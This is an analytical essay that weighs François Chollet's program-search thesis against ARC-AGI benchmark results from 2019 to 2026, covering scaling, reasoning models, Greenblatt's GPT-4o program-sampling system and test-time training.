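# Predictions from the program-search thesis about language model limits, and how they fared

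## The thesis, the ARC puzzles and the predictions to be scored

The program-search thesis holds that to handle a problem it has not seen before, a machine must assemble a new program, meaning any set of steps that turns an input into an output. On this view, a system that can only retrieve programs it has already learned will do well on familiar problems and fail on new ones. Making the system larger gives it more programs to retrieve but does not enable it to write new ones. The thesis is aimed mainly at large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across a vast quantity of writing.

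François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library and worked at Google until late 2024, is the main advocate of the program-search thesis. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that he designed so that retrieval would not solve them. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a competition with over a million dollars in prizes for solving them. Unlike most people who say language models have limits, Chollet tied his claim to a public test with numerical scores, so it can be checked.

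### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) begins by criticizing how AI researchers measured progress, which was to compare machines with people at chess, Go or video games. A developer can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice data, so a high score is little evidence that the system could learn anything else. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is a sign of intelligence in a person, but the same inference doesn't work for a chess program.

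His alternative is to define intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of this over the tasks in question, weighted by how much we value each one. Priors are what the system already knows about the task before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice.

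Chollet makes these terms exact with algorithmic complexity. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets t for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, Train the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice examples, and S the system before any learning. Then:

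- generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | Train, S) ÷ H(Sol)
- priors = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | S)) ÷ H(Sol)

Experience is the total amount by which each new piece of data shortens what remains to be worked out, divided by H(Sol). A system with the answer built in faces a generalisation difficulty near zero, so it gets almost no credit for a perfect score. No algorithm can compute H for arbitrary strings, so the formula can't be used to score a particular machine. Chollet offered it as a guide to building better tests and said he was not trying to state the "one true" definition.

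Not everyone accepts the definition, even as a guide. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, grants that efficiency at acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Forecasts about ARC can still be scored, because whether they come true does not depend on what intelligence is. But the second concern limits how much we can infer from an ARC score about anything else.

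### Fetching programs and writing them

The 2019 paper came before the boom in language models, and Chollet explained his view of those models in October 2023. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* begins with word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as lists of numbers, or vectors. Its creators found that they could do arithmetic on meanings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Chollet argues that a modern language model contains millions of far more complicated operations of this sort, which he calls vector programs. In his account, a prompt to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare works like a database query. The words "rewrite in the style of" pick out a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Because the database is continuous, the model can also blend neighbouring programs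 and return things nobody stored in it. He calls this "only a mental model", and he did not arrive at it by finding such programs inside a network.

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on the thesis for an hour and a half in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet distinguished two things people call reasoning. One is recognising which stored template fits a problem, putting in the new values and running it. The other is building a new program out of pieces of existing ones when no template fits. Language models, he said, do the first. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. Models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, though a system that had the general algorithm would work for any shift.

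Patel's best counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary placed in its prompt. Chollet replied that the model must have taken the template it needed from its enormous training data. This is a weak spot in his account because few outsiders can inspect that data, so a defender can explain almost any success as retrieval of something unseen. Chollet gave a better answer when Patel asked why the middle layers of a network could not themselves be searching for programs. "Possibly. Why not?" he said, but in that case the models ought to solve ARC, since the program behind any ARC puzzle is only a few simple lines of Python. This answer allowed scores on a public test to serve as evidence about a mechanism nobody could see.

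### A grid puzzle worked by hand

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average in the original set. Each pair is an input and the output that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver then gets a new input and must get every cell of the output right. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which covers objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that things move towards goals. Here is a small example in the same style, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

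```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
1 0 0     0 0 2      0 1 0     0 2 0      1 1 0     ? ? ?
1 1 0  →  0 2 2      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 1  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      1 0 0     0 0 2      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Blue turns red in both examples. The movement is less obvious. In Example 1 the coloured cells could have slid right until they hit the edge. Example 2 rules this out, because the blue cell in the middle of the top row stays put with an empty space beside it. A left-right mirror image fits both examples. Applied to the test, it gives a top row of 0 2 2, a middle row of 2 0 0 and an empty bottom row. The sliding rule would have got the middle row wrong. As a program:

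```
def solve(grid):
    mirrored = [row[::-1] for row in grid]
    return [[2 if c == 1 else c for c in row] for row in mirrored]
```

A computer can find this without any insight by trying every combination of basic operations, or primitives, from a library (such as mirror, rotate, crop or turn blue to red) until one reproduces all the examples. With 50 primitives there are only 2,500 two-step programs, which a computer can search almost instantly. But each further step multiplies the count by 50, so there are 312.5 million five-step programs. Chollet told Patel that the libraries ARC researchers actually used had 100 to 200 primitives, which gives between 10 billion and 320 billion five-step programs. Turning blue to red is only one of 90 possible recolourings among ten colours.

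A neural network could make the search smaller by guiding it. If the network used the examples to cut the 50 options at each step to the five most plausible, a five-step search would have 3,125 candidates, a hundred thousand times fewer. But the network has to be accurate, because one that keeps the right option nine times out of ten at each step will preserve the whole five-step solution only about 59% of the time.

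A program that fits the examples may still be the wrong one. "Turn every coloured cell red" fits both examples above as well as "turn blue red" does, but the two would give different results on a test grid with a green cell. Chollet recognised this problem in 2019 and warned that picking the simplest program that fits would often fail. He still thought ARC was "perhaps best understood as a program synthesis benchmark". Program synthesis is the study of how to generate programs from examples or specifications. The solver he sketched would generate candidate programs in a purpose-built language of primitives, apply a learned ranking to them, and make three guesses per test grid.

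### Three generations of ARC, and some vocabulary

The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Chollet and his colleagues use the term for a system that could learn every skill people can learn, and do so just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same static grids but longer chains of rules. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation previewed in July 2025 and launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", so players must work out for themselves what counts as winning.

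Each generation comes in several sets, and scores on different sets are not interchangeable. Anyone can download the public tasks, so a model may well have trained on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which is unpublished but passes through the companies' servers. It keeps a fully private set for its competitions.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2019 to 2024, the field put most of its effort into doing more of it. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In 2022, researchers found that writing one improves a model's reasoning. A reasoning model is further trained, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI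 o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes it as having extra time to generate and refine its reasoning.

Test-time adaptation covers any method that changes what a system does for a particular task while solving it, whether by searching, reasoning at length or updating the model's weights on the task's examples. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet said that AI research turned towards test-time adaptation in 2024.

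### Three claims under one name

Talk of "the" thesis runs together at least three claims, and a single result can refute one of them while supporting another.

The scaling claim is that larger pretrained models, without adaptation at test time, will not solve novel abstraction tasks. Chollet argues that a trained network is one big curve fitted to its data, reliable near that data and unreliable far from it. He has kept to this claim throughout, and *ARC-AGI-3* repeats it for the base models of 2026. It is also the easiest claim to test, by checking whether scores rise with size among models that answer directly.

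The architecture claim is that success requires an explicit search over executable symbolic programs, guided by a neural network. In June 2024 Chollet described the future system as mostly search, with deep learning supplying intuition about where to look next and when to backtrack. A year later he described much the same system. The version in The Decoder adds a growing library of reusable abstractions, from which the system assembles each new program much as a software engineer draws on existing code. The scaling claim does not entail the architecture claim, since pretraining alone could fail and something quite unlike symbolic search could succeed.

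Under the broad claim, any system that solves novel tasks counts as doing program search, whatever its design. Chollet has not said this outright, but he came close in the Patel interview when discussing Jack Cole, an ARC competitor who fine-tuned a small language model separately on each puzzle before answering. Chollet called this "effectively a form of program synthesis". He said conventional program search combines a few primitives in deep, intricate ways, while Cole's model combines millions of learned primitives in shallow ways, and he placed the two at opposite ends of one spectrum. By December 2024, ARC Prize was also describing o1 and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, in terms of program search.

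This usage predates the results for OpenAI's o3, so it would be unfair to say that Chollet invented it to rescue the thesis, but it is very permissive. If adjusting a network's weights by gradient descent is program synthesis, it's hard to think of a way of solving a new puzzle that would not be. A rival method's success could therefore count against the architecture claim but not the broad claim, because the rival method would also be classed as program synthesis.

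### What would have counted against him

In his 2019 paper, years before o3, Chollet called his claims about ARC "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong, especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts. He expected progress on ARC to show whether they were right.

In the interview, Patel asked Chollet three times, in different ways, what would change his mind. Chollet said he would need to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model meets a task truly novel relative to its training data and adapts on the fly. Patel asked whether a language model scoring 80% on ARC within a year would mean that such models were on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. He said that generating millions of ARC-like puzzles and training on them would be cheating, because some would inevitably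 overlap with the test set, but that letting a language model write and run Python would be fine.

The proviso follows from the 2019 definition, which divides by priors and experience, so it isn't an evasion. But AI companies rarely say what they train on, and a condition that only the company can check will leave room for argument after almost any result. He also gave no number for "critical mass", and the 80% is the most definite thing he offered.

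### The six predictions

A prediction counts as right if what it forecast happened on the test it named, taking its words in the sense they had when Chollet or ARC Prize published them and ignoring later reinterpretations. It counts as wrong if the opposite happened under conditions Chollet had accepted in advance. It is too vague to score if advocates and critics could both cite the same result in their favour, or if no result by December 2026 could have counted against it. For a prediction with no deadline, the verdict rests on the evidence up to December 2026. Several predictions contain a "might" or a "potentially", which makes them almost impossible to refute if read strictly. If a hedged prediction includes a number, the verdict applies to the number, and a success counts for less than an unhedged one would.

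1. Scale alone will not solve ARC (June 2024). Chollet told Patel that a larger model facing something truly novel, such as an ARC puzzle, "will fail". In December 2024 he repeated the point in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024): to "train a bigger version on more data" is "not enough". This is the scaling claim, and a high score from a pretrained model without test-time adaptation would refute it. He also said he was "pretty skeptical" that "an LLM" would reach 80% within a year. That version has a deadline, June 2025, and a loose end, since it doesn't say whether a reasoning model is still an LLM.

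2. Progress will come from neural-guided program search (June 2024). Chollet forecast that the people winning the ARC competition, and making the most progress towards near-term AGI, would be those who "merge the deep learning paradigm and the discrete program search paradigm". The outer structure would be the search. On the architecture claim this is a real forecast, which fails if the leading systems have no such structure. On the broad claim it can't fail.

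3. OpenAI's o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 (December 2024). The post on o3 says that early data suggest the new benchmark will pose a serious challenge, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute", while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. It is the most precise of the six. One complication is that, according to a note added to the post in April 2025, the o3 that OpenAI eventually released was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

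4. Reasoning in plain language will depend on human-written examples, and will go wrong where execution cannot check it (December 2024). In the same ARC Prize post Chollet described o3 as searching among programs written in ordinary language, and saw two handicaps in this. Another model has to judge such a program, because nobody can simply run it, and the judgement "might go wrong when operating out of distribution", that is, on problems unlike those in training. And the system could not teach itself the skill as a game-playing program can, being "reliant on expert-labeled, human-generated CoT data", where CoT is chain of thought. The parts can come apart, so each needs its own verdict. A model that learned to reason well without human-written chains would refute the part about dependence.

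5. People will still be able to make tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI (December 2024). Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when making such tasks "becomes simply impossible". In January 2025 he and Knoop added, in a post by ARC Prize (2025), that many such tasks remained and that future versions of the benchmark would aim to shrink the gap towards zero. The prediction has no end date and allows its author to keep designing new tests, so the fall of any one benchmark does not refute it. At a given date one can still ask whether an unsolved test of this kind exists.

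6. Action efficiency will keep separating people from AI (2025 and 2026). Action efficiency is how few moves an agent needs in an unfamiliar game compared with a human baseline. The preview page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, speaks of a wide gap between people and machines in learning efficiency and adds: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Taken literally, that is a criterion for AGI with no forecast in it. The forecast lies in the choice of measure. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* links it directly to the 2019 definition, and at the March 2026 launch the foundation put people at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%, figures that were true of launch day only. The technical report sets the bar for refuting it: an AI system that matches or beats human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, on first meeting them.

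## Larger models without reasoning, 2020 to 2026

If a bigger pretrained model is only a bigger store of patterns, its ARC scores should stay low however much it grows. Scores did stay low for about five years. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's post on o3. GPT-4, released in March 2023, presumably scored in the low single digits. Chollet later added GPT-4.5 to the comparison. It was OpenAI's largest model when it appeared in February 2025, and it scored about 10%, according to The Decoder.

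OpenAI has not published the sizes of the later models, so outsiders can't plot score against scale exactly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second benchmark, puts the growth of base language models between 2020 and early 2024 at more than 10,000-fold. Scores rose five percentage points over those four tenfold increases. At the same rate, a model would need another sixty tenfold increases to reach 80%. A straight-line projection that long is unreliable, but it gives a sense of how little the scores moved. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition had already reached 20% on the fully private set using program synthesis, and the best score by any method was still only about 34% in early 2024.

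### Problems with the usual series

GPT-4o's 5% is its score on the semi-private set. It scored 9% on the public set, so the choice of set affects the score almost as much as four years of scaling did.

GPT-3 may have scored zero simply because it could not read the larger puzzles in full. It could read only about 2,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and three example pairs of 20 by 20 grids contain 2,400 cells. At one token per cell, those examples alone would exceed the limit.

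The series also omits the best direct-answer model of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 14% on the semi-private set in tests that ARC Prize published alongside its o1 results, nearly three times GPT-4o's score and higher than GPT-4.5's the next year. The table adds three 2025 models, two of them from a later comparison by ARC Prize.

| Model answering without extended reasoning | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
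|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 2024 | 4.5% | – |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | 5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2024 | 14% | – |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | about 10% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The newer models are not reliably better than the older ones. Size probably helps somewhat, since GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, but no model in the table reached 15%. The two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is so wide that a better baseline would hardly change the comparison.

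The zeros on ARC-AGI-2 are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly every model did badly on the benchmark when it launched in March 2025, including models that did reason. In May ARC Prize reported that no leading model had passed 5%, although comparable models were getting between 20% and 50% on ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.3%, which on a set of 120 tasks is one or two puzzles more than Grok 3 solved. When almost every system scores near zero, the scores are little help in judging which has the better design, so ARC-AGI-1 was the more informative benchmark in 2025.

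### With more and less reasoning

Under the scaling claim, scores are low because models do not adapt at test time, so adding reasoning should raise scores in a way that adding size does not. The first comparison showed only a small gain. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took about ten times as long.

By mid-2025 the contrast was sharper. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, three times the score of Grok 3, which does not reason. It cost almost the same, at 0.99 cents a task against 0.93. The smaller model did better, as one would expect from Chollet's account.

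A better experiment would take one model and vary only the reasoning. Some 2026 results come close. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives scores for a Chinese open-weight model, released in July 2026, at three levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More reasoning raised scores by five points on the easier benchmark and by 15 on the harder one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained less. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both the High and Max reasoning settings, and that its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 88.3% to 90.4%. But both comparisons measure what extra reasoning adds to a model that already reasons, while the scaling claim is about how models perform without reasoning.

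DeepSeek's low setting scored 84%. Less than two years earlier, o1-preview had scored 18% on the same benchmark. Both models reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Much of the improvement must come from training, which could mean better pretraining, reinforcement learning on reasoning, practice on similar puzzles or some mixture. The scores alone don't show which. Test-time reasoning may be necessary for a high score, but it is a poor explanation of the whole rise since 2024.

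ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with reasoning effort set to "none", scored 35.2% or 96.7% on the benchmark's interactive games, depending on the software around it. This result looks more threatening to the claim, but reasoning was only nominally off, and the model was adapting during the test. It could act, see what happened and carry information forward, which isn't possible when giving a single answer to a static puzzle.

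### Why "reasoning off" is not "pretraining only"

Even a complete set of scores with reasoning on and off would not settle the scaling claim, which concerns how a model is trained as well as how it answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines its "Base LLMs" category only by how a model answers, as "single-shot inference" without extended reasoning. By 2026, this was no longer a reliable guide to how a model had been trained.

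DeepSeek V4 Flash uses the same underlying model in its reasoning and non-reasoning modes. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the July version improved through a new round of fine-tuning on an unchanged architecture. Turning reasoning off does not undo that training. A model trained to work through thousands of problems at length may have learned to do some of the steps internally, and would then score better when answering directly than it would have after pretraining alone. It may also write out some working in its visible reply, unless the prompt forbids it.

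Training on similar puzzles is a further complication. OpenAI trained the o3 that ARC Prize tested on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, which exists for that purpose. Other companies could have gone further and generated lookalike puzzles in bulk, which Chollet had told Patel would be cheating. All five models in the o1 comparison did better on public tasks than on semi-private ones, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling furthest, from 21% to 14%. Leaked puzzles could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the sets. Testing on hidden tasks seems a worthwhile precaution because it stops a model from memorising the answers, though a company can still train the model on many similar puzzles.

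Each of these complications would make a model with reasoning off look better than pretraining alone had made it. A low score with reasoning off is therefore good evidence for the scaling claim, while a high score would be only weak evidence against it. Properly refuting the claim would require a high score from a model tested at the end of pretraining, and ideally some knowledge of what was in the pretraining data.

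### Whether the models can read the grids

A rival explanation for the low scores is that the models had trouble perceiving the puzzles. A person sees a coloured picture, while a language model usually receives rows of digits, one after another. In a grid 20 cells wide, a cell's neighbour to the right is the next digit, but its neighbour below is 20 digits further on. A vertical blue line, obvious to a person, becomes a 1 that recurs every 20 digits. Mirroring each row from left to right, as in the earlier example, is fairly easy in this format, but following a diagonal or noticing a hole in a shape is much harder.

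Scoring makes this worse, because a single wrong cell fails the task. Suppose a model has worked out the rule for a task with a 10 by 10 output, and gets each cell right independently with the same probability. It would produce a perfect grid 0.6% of the time at 95% accuracy per cell, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a model could improve steadily for years while its ARC score stayed near zero. A low score also need not mean that the model failed to find the rule.

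Researchers could test this by giving one model the same puzzles in several formats, such as digits, images and lists of objects with their coordinates, while holding its reasoning effort fixed. If the model scored much higher with the lists of objects, perception was a large part of the problem.

Grok 3 Mini did better than the larger Grok 3 on the same puzzles, which defenders of the thesis can attribute to its reasoning. This result shows that the format didn't make the puzzles impossible, but perception could still have been the main difficulty. A model can use its chain of thought to rebuild the picture, going through the grid row by row and noting where each object starts and ends. Reasoning would then be compensating at least partly for poor perception, and the gap between reasoning and direct answers would be weaker evidence about the ability to write new programs.

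This objection does not affect Chollet's forecast that larger models would fail at ARC, because the forecast did not depend on why they failed. It does make the failure weaker evidence for his theory. In the Patel interview, he had argued that if networks were searching for programs internally, they ought to solve ARC. But a network that found the right program and then misread the grid would also fail.

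### What scale contributes to reasoning

Some defenders of scaling accept the low scores but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. They argue that pretraining and test-time reasoning work together, and that scores from direct answers don't measure most of what a larger model gains.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did on the attempts that succeeded. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen. A base model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A better base model that succeeds once in 20 has a 56% chance. Both would score very low on a leaderboard, at 0.1% and 5%, but the second produces far more successes for training to strengthen. By this argument, the small rise from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5% could have mattered a great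 deal.

The 2026 scores offer some support. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but it sells Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as its small, medium and large ones. The 5.5 versions were all released within about two weeks of one another in September and October 2026. Their best ARC-AGI-2 scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 61.3% for Haiku, 83.9% for Sonnet and 93.3% for Opus. If the names track size, larger models do considerably better once all of them can reason.

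DeepSeek's larger model, by contrast, did little or no better than its smaller one. The August version of V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly six times V4 Flash's 284 billion. Their best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were 61.3% for Pro and 61.4% for Flash, and on ARC-AGI-1 Pro led by only 1.5 points. Neither comparison isolates size, because a company may also train its larger models for longer or on better data. Still, this evidence makes it hard to argue either that scale has stopped mattering or that it reliably helps.

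Chollet wrote that training a bigger model on more data was "not enough", which leaves open that it is useful or even indispensable. Some slogans attached to his view go further and claim that scaling is finished. Anthropic's results count against that claim more than against Chollet's.

### Verdict on the scaling claim

The first prediction was right as Chollet worded it. From 2020 to early 2025, the leading direct-answer models stayed below 15% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, despite an enormous increase in scale. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 24% and 22% with reasoning off on ARC Prize's leaderboard, still far from solving the benchmark and far behind the best reasoning models. The 2026 results add less support than their high scores might suggest, because the results on static puzzles come from models with reasoning switched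 on. But none of them is a high score from pretraining alone, which would refute him.

He also doubted that "an LLM" would reach 80% by June 2025. No direct-answer model came close, but OpenAI's o3 passed 80% in December 2024, so this version of the prediction was wrong if o3 counts as an LLM.

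## GPT-4o writing thousands of programs, and the other hybrids of 2024

When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved only 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the same model to solve about half of a sample of the public puzzles. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes generating around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and running them to see which reproduced the examples. Chollet saw this as the kind of program search he recommends, while Greenblatt thought it showed that Chollet was wrong about language models.

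### How the system worked

Greenblatt began a few days before Patel recorded his interview with Chollet, and the work took about six days. The system went through five steps for each puzzle.

1. It gave GPT-4o the grids as images and as text. The text listed the coordinates of each colour and each connected shape, and often the cells that changed between input and output. Greenblatt added handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning, which brought a typical prompt to about 30,000 tokens.
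2. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule in words and then wrote a Python function to carry it out. The system repeated this about 5,000 times.
3. A computer ran every function on the example inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs.
4. If few functions passed, the system picked the 12 that came closest, showed GPT-4o what each had got wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs.
5. The functions that fitted all the examples then voted. The system ran them on the test input and submitted the three most common answers.

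Greenblatt tested this on 100 randomly chosen public puzzles, so the 50% has a standard error of about five points. With two guesses instead of three, the score was 48%. He also reported how earlier and simpler versions did:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
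| Four prompts combined, with revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. At that rate, the 3,040 extra programs in the last row should have added two points, but they added 13. The difference is that GPT-4o wrote the extra programs after seeing how an earlier attempt had failed. Greenblatt estimated that without this feedback, the best prompt would need 100,000 programs to reach 50%.

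Better descriptions of the grids also helped. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach 37%. GPT-4o could not reliably read colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and it often made off-by-one errors in its code. This supports the suspicion that poor perception lowered the scores of models that answered directly.

### What the model contributes and what the search contributes

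Suppose a model writes a correct program for some puzzle with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 1,000 attempts and 98% in 8,000. The model would almost always fail this puzzle on a benchmark that allows two or three guesses, even though it nearly always produces a solution given enough attempts.

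But the search only works because p is not much smaller. The earlier library of 50 primitives allowed 312.5 million five-step programs. If only one of them is right, 8,000 random draws have about one chance in 39,000 of including it. A model that gets it right once in 2,000 attempts does about 156,000 times better than chance on each attempt, and sampling 8,000 times then multiplies its success rate by nearly 2,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they probably understate the model's contribution, because Python allows vastly more programs than a library of 50 primitives does.

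Greenblatt's score across all the puzzles rose by about three points with each doubling of attempts, which is what one would expect if p varied enormously from puzzle to puzzle. The chance of solving a single puzzle with p at 0.05% would instead rise from 12% at 250 attempts to 98% at 8,000 and then level off. Three points per doubling is ten points per tenfold increase, so each tenfold increase in attempts brought roughly another tenth of the puzzles within reach. This fits poorly with a simple retrieval account, in which GPT-4o either has the right template or lacks it, and better with Chollet's fuller account, in which a model can also blend neighbouring templates with varying success.

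The system has to pick out the correct program as well as produce it. Suppose the right program turns up in 0.05% of attempts, and a wrong one that happens to fit the examples turns up in 0.1%. Among 8,000 programs, about four will be right and eight will be wrong in this way, so the wrong answer will win the vote. More sampling won't fix this, though having three guesses helps. ARC suits the method unusually well because every puzzle comes with examples that can serve as a test. When ARC Prize compared Greenblatt's results with o1's, it made the related point that accuracy can keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as the search has an external verifier.

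Later in 2024 Jeremy Berman, co-founder of the start-up Params, scored higher than Greenblatt with fewer programs. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman credits Greenblatt's post with prompting the attempt. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how his system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python functions, kept the best ones, and had the model write variations on them over several rounds. With at most 500 functions per puzzle, it scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone and a verified 43% for Greenblatt's system, which used 2,048 programs per puzzle. Berman used a stronger model than Greenblatt, so feedback can't explain all of the improvement, but the result agrees with Greenblatt's finding about revision.

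### Two readings of Greenblatt's result

In a reply that a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, Chollet said that anyone who generates many programs, checks them by running them and keeps those that work is "doing program synthesis". The language model provides intuition about where to look, and the Python interpreter does the exact checking that a neural network can't. He called the combination neurosymbolic, meaning it joins a neural network to explicit symbols such as code. He had already told Patel that letting a model write and run Python would be fair, so this was not a rationalisation after the fact.

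Greenblatt's argument was about what happens inside the model. He set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Scoring around 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning during the test.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn during the test.

He rejected the last claim. He argued that six thousand random Python programs would not contain the answer, so GPT-4o must have used the examples to work out roughly what the rule was. He thought this was learning, though much weaker than a person's.

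The first of those claims is the easiest to doubt. The 2020 competition winner reached 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, with no language model, and all the 2020 entries pooled solved nearly half of the private puzzles. If brute force can get that far, a score of 50% doesn't by itself show that a system learned anything. Greenblatt acknowledged this concern but thought it applied much less to his method. That seems right, because a few thousand programs are far too few to succeed by brute force.

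GPT-4o might also have seen the public puzzles in training, since they are on GitHub. But this probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the verified run on unpublished puzzles scored 43% with about a quarter as many programs. Greenblatt had also claimed a record by comparing his 50% on public puzzles with the previous best of 34% on private ones. He withdrew that claim after readers pointed out that the record-holder scored about 52% on the public set, and agreed that he would not have made it had he known.

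This experiment partly supported both men, because the system was a neural network guiding a search over executable programs, and the network contributed more than a lookup table would. One reader objected that the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting if using a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic. Another answered that the claim still rules out a high score from a model that takes the puzzle as a prompt and returns the answer. By the end of the year, several teams had nearly built such a model.

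### Training on the puzzle in hand

The main 2024 competition, on the data-science platform Kaggle, did not allow internet access, so nobody could use GPT-4o. Entrants had 12 hours on modest graphics processors to solve 100 fully private puzzles, or about seven minutes each. The most successful teams applied test-time training to small open models, which means updating a model's weights on the examples from one task, or a batch of tasks, before it answers.

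Three or so pairs of grids is very little to train on. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) create more exercises by hiding one pair at a time and training the model to predict that pair's output from the others. They add variations by flipping or rotating the grids and swapping colours, up to 250 exercises per puzzle. Gradient descent adjusts a small set of add-on weights, and the model then predicts the test grid directly. The researchers start each new puzzle with fresh add-on weights.

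With test-time training and a vote over transformed copies of the puzzle, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public set. In a smaller experiment on 80 puzzles, models with one billion and three billion parameters scored equally well after test-time training, although the larger had started ahead. Both results are good evidence for the scaling claim, because adapting a model to each puzzle made a large difference without making the model bigger.

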